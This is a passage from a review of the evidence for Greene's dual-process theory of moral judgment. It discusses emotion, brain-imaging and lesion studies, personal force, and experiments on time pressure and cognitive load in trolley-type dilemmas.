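Valdesolo and DeSteno (2006) found that people who had just watched an unrelated funny clip were more likely to accept pushing the man in the footbridge case, according to Avramova and Inbar's *Emotion and moral judgment* (2013). This fits Greene's theory if amusement offsets the alarm the case would otherwise set off. But Avramova and Inbar add that elevation, the uplifting feeling of witnessing great goodness, makes people less utilitarian. So feeling good cannot be enough to make people accept the sacrifice. Amusement may have a narrower effect, such as making it harder to take a killing seriously.

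Anger about one case can also affect judgments of another, but this seems to depend on whether people believe the wrongdoer was punished. Avramova and Inbar describe an experiment by Goldberg and colleagues in which participants watched a man beat up a teenager and then judged unrelated cases of careless or reckless harm. Some participants heard that the attacker had been caught and punished, and others that he had got away with it. Their anger at him led to harsher punishments in the unrelated cases only if they thought he had gone unpunished. If anger simply affected whatever people judged next, his punishment should have mattered much less.

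### Offence and outrage

The rest of Greene's evidence in this area concerns people's feelings about the case itself. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) asked people in Brazil and the United States about offensive but harmless acts, such as using an old national flag to clean a bathroom. Whether people said an act would bother them predicted their condemnation better than whether they thought it hurt anyone. But "it would bother me to see that" may just be another way of saying "I think that's wrong". And in a later study that Landy and Goodwin describe, about spitting into a napkin at a dinner party, people's disgust predicted their condemnation less well than their belief that the act had affected someone badly.

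Most of these stories have little to do with deontology, as Greene acknowledged. In the clearest exception, a son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, then doesn't because he is busy. Among adults of high social and economic status, between 3% and 7% in each city said that someone should stop or punish him. Among those of low status, the figure ranged from 20% in Philadelphia to 57% in Recife. Greene explained this difference by arguing that education helps people control their emotional responses. But the groups may instead have learned different rules about what children owe their parents. The researchers also did not report whether the son's behaviour bothered people, so the most relevant story provides no direct evidence about emotion.

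The evidence on punishment looks much stronger. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) gave people cases of corporate wrongdoing, such as one in which a worker became anaemic after exposure to benzene. People rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and how severely the company should be punished. Across the cases, the correlation between average outrage and average punishment was 0.98.

This figure is less impressive than it looks. Averaging hides disagreements between people, so the correlation for individuals could be much lower. More importantly, people rated how outrageous the behaviour was, not how angry they felt. Calling something outrageous is already a moral judgment, so the correlation may show only that people want to punish behaviour in proportion to how bad they think it is.

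Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) found a weaker link between people's reported moral outrage and punishment. Participants also mostly ignored facts relevant to deterrence. If a crime is hard to detect, a harsher sentence may be necessary to deter people, but participants did not adjust their sentences for this. When told to think about deterrence, participants raised the sentences for every crime. These results are good evidence that people punish mainly to give offenders what they deserve, which is a characteristically deontological aim, but they are not evidence that emotion produces that aim, because someone could calmly believe in just deserts.

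A correlation between outrage and moral condemnation cannot show which came first. Suppose a factory owner knowingly exposes his workers to benzene. An observer might feel outraged and therefore conclude that he did wrong. Or she might conclude that he did wrong because he knowingly endangered people, and feel outraged as a result. Either process would produce the correlation. Carlsmith and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the severity of a crime affected punishment through outrage, but fitting such a model requires assuming a causal order, so it cannot establish one.

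Outrage might also follow the judgment that the owner did wrong and then cause the wish to punish him. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* describes the general possibility that emotion motivates what people do after a moral judgment without helping to produce the judgment.

The same problem affects *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, which compared several emotions. Each of its 400 participants read one of 40 short stories, then rated their emotions and how morally good or bad the act was. Anger was strongly related to moral judgment and disgust was not. That may help explain why the disgust experiments failed, but people are usually angry *because* they think someone has done wrong.

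### Sympathy for one particular person

People often give more to help a particular person than to help many unknown ones. Greene's example is Baby Jessica, who fell into a well in Texas in 1987 and whose family received more than $700,000. However, donors had learned a lot about her and might have had good reasons for choosing to help her.

Small and Loewenstein (2003) designed an experiment to rule out such reasons. Players each received $10, and some then lost it by drawing a card. Those who kept their money could share it with one of the losers, whom they knew only by number. Some drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. The first group gave 60% more on average, even though they learned nothing about the person from the number. In a second experiment, people gave 25% more on average towards a home for a needy family if the family had already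 been chosen, though they too learned nothing more about it.

This design comes closer to the ideal experiment because the relevant facts stay the same. In a follow-up, players who gave more also reported more sympathy and pity, so emotion is a plausible explanation. But the researchers did not manipulate sympathy, and generous people may report more of it because they have just been generous. The players also did not have to judge whether they had a duty to give. Greene predicted, but did not show, that most people would probably defend helping someone like Baby Jessica by appealing to duty.

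Later research has raised doubts about the broader effect. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated a well-known 2007 experiment that compared an appeal for one named girl with one based on statistics about hunger. They found no evidence that people gave more to the girl. This result weakens the case for basing a theory of moral duty on the effect, though it does not directly refute the experiment with numbered players, which used a different comparison.

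### Drugs

Drugs can change how people react to a dilemma even when its wording stays the same. In *Serotonin selectively modulates harm aversion in moral judgment and behavior*, Crockett and colleagues (2010) gave healthy volunteers a dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases serotonin activity in the brain. The drug made them more likely to say that it was wrong to harm one person to save several, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid, as in the footbridge case. This is some of the best evidence for claim 1 because the researchers altered participants' serotonin activity and their deontological judgments changed with it.

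Citalopram may increase a general aversion to harm rather than an emotion about breaking a moral rule. In a later experiment with real electric shocks, Crockett and colleagues (2015) found that the drug made people give up more money to spare themselves pain, as well as to spare a stranger pain.

In *Beta adrenergic blockade reduces utilitarian judgement*, Terbeck and colleagues (2013) reported a result that is harder to reconcile with claim 1. Propranolol, a drug that slows the heart and dampens bodily arousal, made people more likely to reject up-close harmful acts, such as pushing the man. If people refuse to push him because the thought of it makes their hearts pound, the drug should have made them more willing to push. Emotion could still be involved, since it is more than a racing heart, but the result does not fit a simple account in which arousal causes the refusal.

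### How much of claim 1 survives

The claim fails for incidental emotion, at least for disgust, which researchers have tested most. If disgust from an unrelated source affects moral judgments at all, the effect is usually too small to turn approval into condemnation. The results for amusement and anger give the claim more support, but they depend on the particular emotion and on what people believe.

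Emotion about the case itself is still a plausible cause of some deontological judgments. The citalopram result supports this directly. The findings on outrage and sympathy are consistent with it, but they would look much the same if the feelings came after the judgments. None of this evidence shows that deontological judgments require emotion, or that they depend on it more than utilitarian judgments do. Studies of people whose emotional responses are impaired by damage to the vmPFC, a region at the front of the brain, provide more direct evidence on both questions.

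The failure of the disgust experiments is reassuring for someone recording people's values. Ruth would probably give the same answer in a smelly interview room as in a clean one. Her dread at the thought of pushing the man is harder to dismiss, because it is a response to what the question describes and may reflect something she cares about.

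## Greene's dual-process theory and the evidence from the brain

Unrelated disgust has little effect on moral judgments, but Greene's theory never relied mainly on disgust experiments. Cushman and colleagues described the evidence for emotion's role in moral judgment as largely neuroscientific. Some of it comes from scanning healthy people while they judge dilemmas, and some from testing people with brain damage. The scans are better known, but the studies of patients can be more informative. Activity in a brain region may merely accompany a judgment, whereas a change in judgment after damage suggests the region normally helps produce it.

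### The alarm and the calculation

Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to push the man off the footbridge. On Greene's theory, up to four things happen:

1. The thought of shoving a man to his death triggers a fast, automatic emotional response against doing it.
2. She compares the outcomes, and losing one life instead of five counts in favour of pushing.
3. Her brain registers a conflict between these two responses.
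4. Either she overrides the emotional response with controlled thought and approves of pushing, or the emotional response wins and she refuses.

In the switch case, turning a trolley onto another track is too impersonal to provoke much emotion, so most people judge by the outcomes and flip the switch.

Greene gave an evolutionary explanation for this difference. Our ancestors could attack each other at close range long before they could reason abstractly, and they needed each other's cooperation to survive. An automatic aversion to close-range violence would have helped them, so he expected people to have inherited one. Harming people by flipping switches is too recent for a similar aversion to have evolved.

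In the crying-baby case, you are hiding from enemy soldiers in a basement with other villagers when your baby starts to cry. If you take your hand off the baby's mouth, the soldiers will hear and kill everyone, including you and the baby. If you keep it there, the baby will suffocate. Killing your own child is horrifying, but this child will die whatever you do. Greene reported that people take a long time over this case and disagree about the answer. He contrasted it with a case in which a teenage girl is deciding whether to kill her unwanted newborn. Everyone his team tested quickly condemned the killing. He thought both cases trigger a powerful emotional response, but only the first gives people a good cost–benefit reason to override it.

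If emotion drives rule-based moral judgments, we would expect people to abandon a rule when the stakes are high enough. Greene noticed that students who refuse to push a man in front of a trolley to save five people often hesitate if the trolley is heading for the detonator of a nuclear bomb that will kill half a million. He concluded that rights feel absolute only until something stronger overrides the feeling. But a student who hesitates could be applying a principle, held by some deontologists, that rights give way when enough lives are at stake.

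Greene's contrast between alarm and currency emotions also predicts which details should matter to Ruth. If she relies on a currency emotion, which gives each consideration a weight, she should care whether the trolley threatens five people or seven, and whether the man is young or near the end of his life. If she responds to an alarm emotion, which is not weighed against other considerations, these details should make little difference. Alarm emotions can also prompt people to act. Greene suggested that most people feel they must save a child drowning in front of them, but not a starving child overseas, because only the nearby child sets off the alarm.

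In later work, Greene compared the mind to a camera, an analogy that Bammel (2024) describes in *Greene’s dual-process moral psychology and the modularity of mind*. A camera's automatic settings quickly take decent pictures in many situations, while its manual mode is slower but gives better results in some. Greene holds that the automatic mode can work without the manual mode, but not the other way round. Ruth would not need to calculate anything to be horrified by the idea of pushing, but calculation could lead her to save five people only if she already cared whether they lived.

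### Scanning people while they judge

Greene and four colleagues first tested the theory in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001). Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, by tracking changes in blood oxygen. In each of two experiments, nine undergraduates lay in a scanner and judged whether the action proposed in each of 60 dilemmas was "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Some dilemmas, such as whether to travel by bus or train, had nothing to do with morality.

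The researchers called a moral dilemma "personal" if the action met three conditions:

- It was likely to cause serious bodily harm.
- The harm would fall on a particular person or on members of a particular group.
- The harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else.

The personal dilemmas included the footbridge case, taking one person's organs to save five, and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The impersonal ones included the switch case, keeping the money from a lost wallet, and voting for a policy that would probably cause more deaths than the alternatives.

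In both experiments, the personal dilemmas produced more activity than the others in three areas that earlier researchers had linked to emotion: the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus. The personal dilemmas also produced less activity in parietal areas linked to working memory, which keeps information in mind during thinking. A frontal area linked to working memory was also less active in the first experiment, but not in the second. Participants were slower to approve of personal harms than to reject them, though other researchers have disputed what this means.

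These scans compared brain activity between types of dilemma rather than between types of answer. Someone who approved of pushing the man had read the same story as someone who refused, so the extra activity could not explain why they disagreed. The two sets of dilemmas also differed in many ways, any of which could have affected the scans. For example, throwing people off a lifeboat is more violent than keeping a stranger's money, and probably easier to picture.

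In *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), Greene's team used data from 41 people to compare brain activity during hard and easy personal dilemmas, which they distinguished by how long people took to answer. Hard dilemmas, such as the crying-baby case, produced more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which many researchers associate with conflict between responses. They also produced more activity in parts of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC) and the inferior parietal lobe, which are active when people plan, reason and control their impulses.

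The researchers then compared only the hard dilemmas to which people said yes, the utilitarian answer, with those to which they said no. The DLPFC and the inferior parietal lobe were more active when people said yes. This is the most direct support from the early scans for claim 2, that utilitarian judgments need deliberation, because the type of dilemma was the same and only the answers differed.

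The scans did not provide matching support for claim 1, that emotion causes deontological judgments. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that the 2004 paper did not report more activity in emotional areas when people said no. The posterior cingulate, one of the areas Greene's team had linked to emotion, was more active when people said yes. The team accepted that this challenged the "overly simple view" that utilitarian judgments come entirely from cognition and deontological ones entirely from emotion.

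In a later study, Amitai Shenhav and Greene (2010) did not find the expected pattern either. People who leaned more towards utilitarian judgments showed more activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. The DLPFC areas in Greene's theory did not show this relationship. Shenhav and Greene offered several explanations, including that the orbitofrontal area might help people regulate their feelings unconsciously.

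Quinlan and Cohen argue that explanations of this kind, offered after the results are known, make the theory impossible to refute. That is too strong, since scientists often have good reason to revise a theory, and the patient studies could have contradicted this one. But their criticism applies to the scans. If more activity in either the DLPFC or an area linked to emotion can count as support when people give utilitarian answers, neither result is a strong test of the theory.

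### From brain activity to mental process

Even the expected results would be hard to interpret. Neuroscientists usually learn what brain regions do by giving people a task, such as looking at frightening pictures, and seeing which regions respond. Greene's team had to work in the opposite direction, inferring the mental process from activity in a region. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference, and it works well only if the region is rarely active during other mental processes.

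Bayes' theorem shows why. Let E mean that a person is having an emotional response and A that a certain region is active. Then:

P(E | A) = P(A | E) × P(E) / [P(A | E) × P(E) + P(A | not E) × P(not E)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that Ruth is having an emotional response, and that the region is active in 80% of people who are having one. If the region is active in only 10% of people who are not, seeing it active raises the chance that Ruth is having one to 89%. If it is active in 60% of people who are not, the chance rises only to 57%. The same activity is good evidence of emotion only in the first case.

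In *The dual track theory of moral decision-making* (2011), the philosopher Colin Klein reviewed later research on the cortical areas that Greene's team had identified. He argued that each area is active in many different emotional and cognitive tasks. He also proposed that people make moral decisions using a network that lets them imagine themselves in other situations and from other points of view. Participants in the footbridge case have to imagine standing next to a stranger and shoving him, which may take more of this kind of imagination than flipping a switch. This difference could explain the extra brain activity without an alarm-like emotional response.

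In 2001, Greene's team ran a small check in which five participants judged dilemmas and also named the colours of emotional and neutral words. The emotional words did not significantly activate the areas that the team had linked to emotion. The team concluded that the effect of the personal dilemmas on the medial frontal gyrus could not come merely from reading emotional words. That conclusion was reasonable, but the result also raises doubts about whether activity in these areas is a reliable sign of emotion. However, words may provoke less feeling than stories about killing, and five people are too few to settle the matter.

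Greene later described some of these areas more broadly. By 2009, he was linking them to the default mode network, a set of regions often active when people's minds wander. Greene and Young (2020) say that people use several systems in moral thinking, including those for imagining distant events and for keeping track of who is who. The scans are consistent with an account that includes an emotional alarm, but also with several other accounts.

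### Intuitive answers and deontological answers

In the footbridge case, the deontological answer is also the more intuitive one. Kahane has argued, for example in *On the Wrong Track*, that Greene's team confused these two properties. The difference in brain activity when people approve of pushing the man may arise because their answer is counterintuitive rather than because it is utilitarian.

Kahane, Wiech and colleagues (2012), in *The neural basis of intuitive and counterintuitive moral judgment*, separated the two properties by adding dilemmas in which the utilitarian answer was the intuitive one. Most of these involved duties less strict than the duty not to kill, such as the duty not to lie. Eighteen people who were not scanned gave their unreflective answers to each dilemma, and the researchers classed an answer as intuitive if at least 12 of them chose it. This left eight dilemmas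 with an intuitive deontological answer and ten with an intuitive utilitarian answer.

| Typical dilemma | Utilitarian answer | Deontological answer |
|---|---|---|
| Killing one person to save several | Counterintuitive | Intuitive |
| Lying to prevent serious harm | Intuitive | Counterintuitive |

If the content of an answer matters most, the scans should differ between the two columns. If intuitiveness matters most, killing someone to save others should look similar on the scans to refusing to tell a life-saving lie, because both are counterintuitive.

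The researchers scanned 16 people. Participants found counterintuitive answers harder to give than intuitive ones, but utilitarian answers no harder than deontological ones. The brain results mostly followed the same pattern. The researchers first identified the areas that were more active when people approved of a killing than when they rejected it. They then compared approving of a killing with approving of a lie. Both answers are utilitarian but only the first is counterintuitive, and many of the same areas differed again, including the rostral anterior cingulate. Finally, they compared approving of a killing with refusing to lie. Both answers are counterintuitive but only the first is utilitarian, and of the areas identified at the start, only the visual cortex differed again.

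The content of the answers did make some difference. Across all the dilemmas, deontological answers went with more activity in the posterior cingulate and the right temporo-parietal junction, while no area was significantly more active for utilitarian answers. The researchers did not report more DLPFC activity when people approved of killing than when they rejected it, although Greene's team had found that difference in 2004. But a study of 16 people could easily miss one, and some of the comparisons of difficulty used data from only 12 of them.

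A weakness of the design is that most of the cases with an intuitive deontological answer involved serious violence, whereas most of the others involved lies and similar wrongs. Some of the differences that the researchers attributed to intuitiveness may therefore reflect how much worse the violent acts were.

Joseph Paxton, Tommaso Bruni and Greene replied with an experiment in which they encouraged some participants to think more carefully before judging one of Greene's original dilemmas and one of the new ones. In the original dilemma, reflection made people more utilitarian. If the deontological answer to the new dilemma needed controlled thought, reflection should have made people more deontological there, but it did not. This is a good argument against treating every unpopular answer as the product of deliberation, but a weaker one against Kahane's main point that some utilitarian answers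 are obvious without much reflection.

In his 2008 chapter, Greene had already accepted that some deontological judgments, such as Kant's refusal to lie to a murderer, are "cognitive". But he claimed that people can reach a distinctively utilitarian judgment, one that conflicts with the deontological answer, only by weighing costs and benefits. Lying to a murderer looks like a counterexample. Greene could reply that people also feel a duty to protect their friends, so the lie is not distinctively utilitarian. This reply saves the claim but restricts it to cases in which no duty or alarm supports the better outcome.

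*Cold or calculating?*, a further analysis of the same 16 people, found that counterintuitive utilitarian answers went with less activity in the subgenual cingulate cortex, which the researchers interpreted as weaker emotional aversion to harming. If their interpretation is right, some people who would push the man may feel little aversion to begin with, rather than overriding a strong one. It is also a reverse inference, so it needs the same caution as Greene's.

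### Patients with vmPFC damage

People with damage to the vmPFC often have blunted emotional responses but normal intelligence. If a feeling normally stops people from pushing the man, these patients should be more willing to do so.

Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) tested six such patients on dilemmas adapted from Greene's. In the hard personal dilemmas, including the footbridge case, the patients gave more utilitarian answers than people with no brain damage or with damage elsewhere in the brain. They judged the impersonal dilemmas much as both comparison groups did. They also rejected personal harms that had no strong justification, so they had not simply stopped caring about right and wrong.

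Elisa Ciaramelli and colleagues (2007) found something similar in seven other patients with vmPFC damage. These patients were more willing than healthy people to accept personal harms, and quicker to do so, but responded normally to impersonal dilemmas. Mario Mendez and colleagues (2005) had already found that people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that often blunts emotion, were unusually likely to approve of pushing the man off the footbridge.

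These results avoid some of the problems with the scans. The patients read the same dilemmas as everyone else, and the researchers could compare their answers directly instead of inferring a difference in judgment from brain activity. But the groups were small, and the researchers could not choose exactly where the damage was. The vmPFC also does more than produce emotions. Greene later suggested that it combines emotional responses with explicit rules into an overall judgment. Damage could therefore change people's answers by disrupting this step as well as by weakening their emotional responses.

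The Brazilian neuroscientists Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza argued that the patients' answers counted against Greene's theory. Their first objection was that the damage seemed to extend into the frontmost part of the prefrontal cortex, near an area that the 2004 scans had linked to utilitarian answers. If people need this part of the brain to reason about costs and benefits, the patients should have given fewer utilitarian answers.

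Quinlan and Cohen describe the exchange that followed. Greene replied that the important damage was in the medial part of the prefrontal cortex, near the midline, and that it had weakened the patients' emotional responses, so they had less to override. He thought another part of the DLPFC, further to the side, was intact and still able to do the cost–benefit reasoning. Moll and de Oliveira-Souza answered that the 2004 study had not linked that part to utilitarian answers in the hard dilemmas.

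Moll and de Oliveira-Souza's second objection came from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. Patients with vmPFC damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do, which seems to show more anger rather than a general loss of emotion. Moll and de Oliveira-Souza suggested that the damage mainly reduces feelings such as guilt and compassion. Without those feelings, a patient might see little reason not to push the man but still get angry about an unfair offer.

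On both accounts, a feeling normally holds people back from pushing, so both support claim 1 for cases of this kind. The disagreement matters more for claim 2. Greene thought the patients reach their utilitarian answers through intact reasoning. On the alternative account, they may need no more reasoning than anyone else, because they feel less guilt or compassion about the man's death. We cannot tell from an increase in utilitarian answers which account is right.

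### Damage elsewhere in the brain

Jack van Honk and colleagues (2022) studied five people with damage to the basolateral amygdala on both sides of the brain. They tended to refuse to sacrifice one person to save many, even when thousands of lives were at stake, whereas healthy people often chose the sacrifice. The amygdala is important for emotion, and Greene's scans had shown more activity in it during personal dilemmas. If deontological judgments depended on emotion and utilitarian ones did not, damage to any emotional region should make people more utilitarian, which is the opposite of what the study found.

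The researchers' explanation draws on studies showing that the basolateral amygdala helps rats and mice choose actions by the value of their outcomes. Without this ability, a person may know that thousands will die but fail to give those deaths enough weight. This fits Greene's idea that utilitarian judgments depend on a currency emotion, but it is hard to reconcile with a simple division of the brain into emotional regions that lead people to reject sacrifice and reasoning regions that lead them to accept it. The finding needs confirmation because the study had only five patients, all with the same rare genetic disease.

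People with damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for memory, also seem to make more deontological judgments. Greene gives this result a lot of weight because it is the opposite of the effect of vmPFC damage. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), he acknowledged a strong case that sacrificial dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one, but maintained that studies of brain damage are strong evidence for two distinct processes.

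The hippocampus fits slightly awkwardly on the reasoning side of the theory, since Greene had located manual mode in the DLPFC. People may need the hippocampus to remember or imagine the details of a dilemma, and may have trouble comparing outcomes without it. But serious memory problems do not always affect people's answers. *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff’s syndrome* reports a study of 20 people with a severe memory disorder that usually follows vitamin B1 deficiency. They chose the intuitive answer about 74% of the time when it was deontological and 65% when it was utilitarian. The figures for 20 healthy people were 74% and 66%.

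### Two systems or one network

Researchers call results like those for the vmPFC and the hippocampus a double dissociation, meaning that damage to one region affects one ability and damage to another affects a different one. This seems to show that the two abilities are separate, and Greene has used this reasoning to argue for two distinct processes in the brain.

Bammel, writing in *Philosophical Psychology*, replies that the conclusion follows only if each kind of judgment has a single main cause. A double dissociation shows that each kind depends on at least one thing the other does not, but it does not show how much else they share. Similarly, bread needs yeast and a sponge cake needs eggs, but a baker may use the same flour, bowl and oven for both.

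Bammel contrasts Greene's view with the view that the brain works through networks that form and dissolve as people do different things. A region may belong to several networks, and no part operates in isolation. On this view, deontological and utilitarian judgments could draw on partly different networks, but not on two independent systems. Bammel's conclusion is conditional on this view being correct, and he notes that cognitive scientists still disagree about how far the brain consists of separate modules.

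Claim 1 could still be true if Bammel is right, because an emotional response could make Ruth refuse to push whether it came from a separate module or from part of a larger network. But it would be harder to treat her judgment as purely emotional and Tom's as purely calculated, since both of their brains would have combined emotion, imagination and beliefs about the outcomes.

### What sets off the alarm

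The brain evidence does not show which features of the footbridge case people respond to. Greene and colleagues called their distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas a "first cut" at finding the features that engage people's emotions.

Greene and colleagues (2009) tried to find out which feature of the footbridge case mattered by changing one detail at a time. In one version, the bystander pushes the man with his hands. In another, he pushes him with a pole, without touching him. In others, he flips a switch that opens a trapdoor under the man, standing either nearby or far away. About three in ten people approved when he used his hands or the pole, compared with about six in ten when he used the trapdoor. Distance made little difference.

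The researchers concluded that the key factor is personal force, which comes directly from a person's own muscles. Pushing with a pole involves personal force, but opening a trapdoor with a switch does not. In a second experiment, personal force mattered mainly when the victim's death was a means of saving the others. Most people approved when the bystander knocked someone off a narrow footbridge while running to reach a switch, even though he knew he would. This finding may also help explain the loop case, where the bystander uses a person to stop the trolley but applies no personal force to him.

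Bence Bago and colleagues (2022) repeated these experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries. Personal force made people less willing to approve of the sacrifice in all three of the study's country groups (Western, Eastern and Southern). In Western countries, the researchers also confirmed that personal force matters more when the death is a means of saving the others. In the other two groups, the evidence for this was inconclusive and depended on which participants they excluded.

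Neither team measured emotion, so the effect of personal force does not prove that an alarm exists. But it casts doubt on some of the reasons people give for their judgments. Thomson argued that shoving a man infringes his rights, but dropping him through a trapdoor infringes them too, and about twice as many people accept the drop. People who cite physical contact are close to identifying what makes the difference, but they would probably object almost as much if the bystander pushed the man with a pole and never touched him.

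## Whether rule-based answers are fast and cost–benefit answers slow

The studies of patients with vmPFC damage did not show whether utilitarian judgments need deliberation (claim 2). Researchers have tested this more directly by timing healthy people's answers and trying to stop them from deliberating.

Quinlan and Cohen describe two predictions that researchers commonly draw from Greene's theory. Both concern dilemmas that provoke an emotional response, such as the footbridge case:

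1. Utilitarian answers should take longer than deontological ones.
2. If something makes deliberation harder, utilitarian answers should become rarer or slower, but deontological answers should not slow down.

Ruth should therefore refuse quickly, while Tom should need some time to say "push". If both have to memorise a string of digits while they decide, Ruth should answer much as before, and Tom should either take longer or refuse.

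### How to stop people deliberating

The simplest method is time pressure. Some participants must answer before a short deadline, while others can take their time or have to wait before answering. Rushed participants may misread the dilemma. Another method is to add cognitive load, for example by having participants memorise a pattern of dots while they judge. Other researchers have tired participants out beforehand by keeping them awake, stressing them or making them exercise hard on a stationary bike.

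Experimenters can also tell people to trust their intuition or to think carefully. But participants may then give the answers they think the experimenter wants, a problem that *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) raises.

These methods compare groups, so they can't show whether any particular person changed her mind. The two-response method can, because each participant answers twice, first under both a tight deadline and cognitive load, then again after reconsidering for as long as they like. If a participant says "push" both times, he did not need the extra time to reach that answer. If he first says "don't push" and then switches, deliberation may have changed his answer.

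### The early support

Greene's team thought that people in their 2001 scanning study were slower to approve of personal harms than to reject them because approving meant overcoming an emotional response.

Jonathan McGuire and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the response times for each dilemma separately and found that a few dilemmas had produced the difference. In these, hardly anyone approved of the harm, and people rejected it quickly. One involved killing a teenager's unwanted newborn, which would save nobody. Quick rejections of such harm lower the average time for deontological answers, but they don't show how people weigh one life against five. When the researchers excluded these dilemmas, the difference disappeared. Greene accepted that the reanalysis had overturned his interpretation of the response times, but he thought other evidence still supported the theory.

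Some of that evidence came from an experiment by Greene and colleagues (2008), in which 82 students judged dilemmas while watching for a particular digit in a stream of numbers. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (Zheng, Wang and Tian, 2025) reports that the extra task slowed utilitarian answers by about three-quarters of a second and had no significant effect on the speed of deontological ones. These response times fit the second prediction, but the load did not make utilitarian answers any less common. Since the students had no deadline, they may have made up for the distraction by taking longer.

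Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig (2011) gave 67 people either a short or a long time to answer, and told another 80 either to answer quickly or to deliberate. Faster answers were more often deontological, but only in dilemmas where someone has to do serious, direct harm to an innocent person and use that person to save the others. That fits Greene's theory well, because these are the cases that should provoke a strong emotional reaction. However, the groups were small, and refusing to do the harm also means doing nothing, so people in a hurry may prefer to leave things as they are, whatever they think about rights.

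### What a slow answer means

Baron and Gürçay (2017) pointed out that people tend to be slow to give answers that are unusual for them, whatever those answers are. If most people reject the sacrifice in a dilemma, the few who accept it will probably be slow even if they haven't overridden an emotion.

To deal with this, they used a model with two quantities. A is a person's general tendency to give utilitarian answers, and D is a dilemma's tendency to produce deontological ones:

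P(utilitarian answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(A − D))

If Tom's A is 2 points higher than the D of the footbridge case, he has an 88% chance of saying "push". If Ruth's A is 2 points lower than D, her chance is 12%, and when she does say "push", she will probably be slow. The comparison of response times is fairest when A equals D, because both answers are then equally likely. If people usually reach utilitarian answers by correcting a deontological first reaction, those answers should still take longer at this point, but across 26 data sets they did not.

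Long response times may instead mean that the decision was close. In Ruff (2026), *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, participants alternated between moral and perceptual choices about the same stimuli. The same type of mathematical model fitted both. In such models, evidence builds up until it favours one option strongly enough, so people are slow when the options are closely matched. People also hesitate when judging which of two nearly equal lines is longer, and that hesitation isn't taken as evidence that they are using reason to override an emotion.

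The first prediction has lost its main support, but response times can still be informative. The 2008 experiment compared answers with and without an extra task, so the rarity of an answer cannot easily explain why the task slowed only the utilitarian ones.

### Utilitarian answers without deliberation

The second prediction failed in a much larger test. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Gustav Tinghög and colleagues (2016) gave four trolley-type dilemmas to more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. About 1,100 answered under time pressure or after a delay, and the rest answered with or without cognitive load. Neither method affected their moral judgments or how much money they gave to charity.

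Zheng and colleagues found the opposite of what the theory predicts. They asked 102 university students whether they would sacrifice one person for five. Students who had to remember a complicated dot pattern chose the sacrifice *more* often than those who had to remember a simple one. When the students instead had to decide whether to stop a friend from making the sacrifice, the difficulty of the pattern had no effect. The researchers suggest that people who are about to cause a death think about their own responsibility for it, and that the harder memory task interrupts this thinking. If so, deliberation sometimes leads people towards the deontological answer. Similarly, *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on research in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences.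 The student experiment is too small to establish much by itself, but it suggests why interfering with deliberation need not push everyone in the same direction.

Other experiments looked for signs that people notice the utilitarian side of a dilemma even when they reject it. Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, distinguish three accounts of what happens when Ruth refuses to push:

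- On a serial account, she has a deontological intuition and stops there. She never considers the benefit of pushing, so she feels no conflict.
- On a parallel account, she starts deliberating at the same time as she has the intuition. She feels a conflict, but only because she has begun to deliberate.
- On a hybrid account, she has two intuitions, one against killing the man and one in favour of saving the five. She feels a conflict without deliberating.

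To decide between them, the researchers gave people ordinary dilemmas and reversed ones, in which they could kill five people to save one. In a reversed dilemma, concern for consequences and respect for rules both favour refusing. If someone refuses in both cases but is less confident about refusing to sacrifice one person for five, the five lives must have had some influence on her, even though she gave the deontological answer.

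People who gave deontological answers did show this drop in confidence. If deliberation had caused it, the drop should have shrunk when people had to remember a complicated pattern of dots, but it didn't. Białek and De Neys concluded that people have utilitarian intuitions as well as deontological ones. But participants read the first part of each dilemma before they saw the dots, so they could have started thinking about the people in danger while their working memory was still free.

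Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) tested utilitarian answers more directly with the two-response method. In one version, people had only a few seconds to give their first answer and had to remember a visual pattern while doing so. The important figure is the share of final utilitarian answers that were utilitarian from the start:

share already utilitarian = (utilitarian both times) / (utilitarian both times + switched to utilitarian)

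Across four studies, over 70% of people who ended with a utilitarian answer had also started with one. If utilitarian answers always came from correcting a deontological intuition, this share would be close to zero.

A weakness of the method is that people may stick with their first answer to seem consistent, which would raise the share. But that cannot explain why their first answer was utilitarian. A better defence of claim 2 is that a few seconds may be enough to notice that five is more than one, even while remembering a pattern. But deliberation that quick and easy would not be the slow, demanding process that the claim describes. The result is also partly consistent with the older theory, since a minority of the final utilitarian answers did follow a deontological one.

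### Why two meta-analyses disagree

*The dual-process approach to human sociality* described "large and consistent evidence" linking intuition to deontological answers in sacrificial dilemmas. Soon afterwards, Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, listed twelve papers in which interfering with or encouraging deliberation had the predicted effect and ten in which it did not. They put the experiment by Greene and colleagues in the second group. Two later meta-analyses of the results seem at first to contradict each other.

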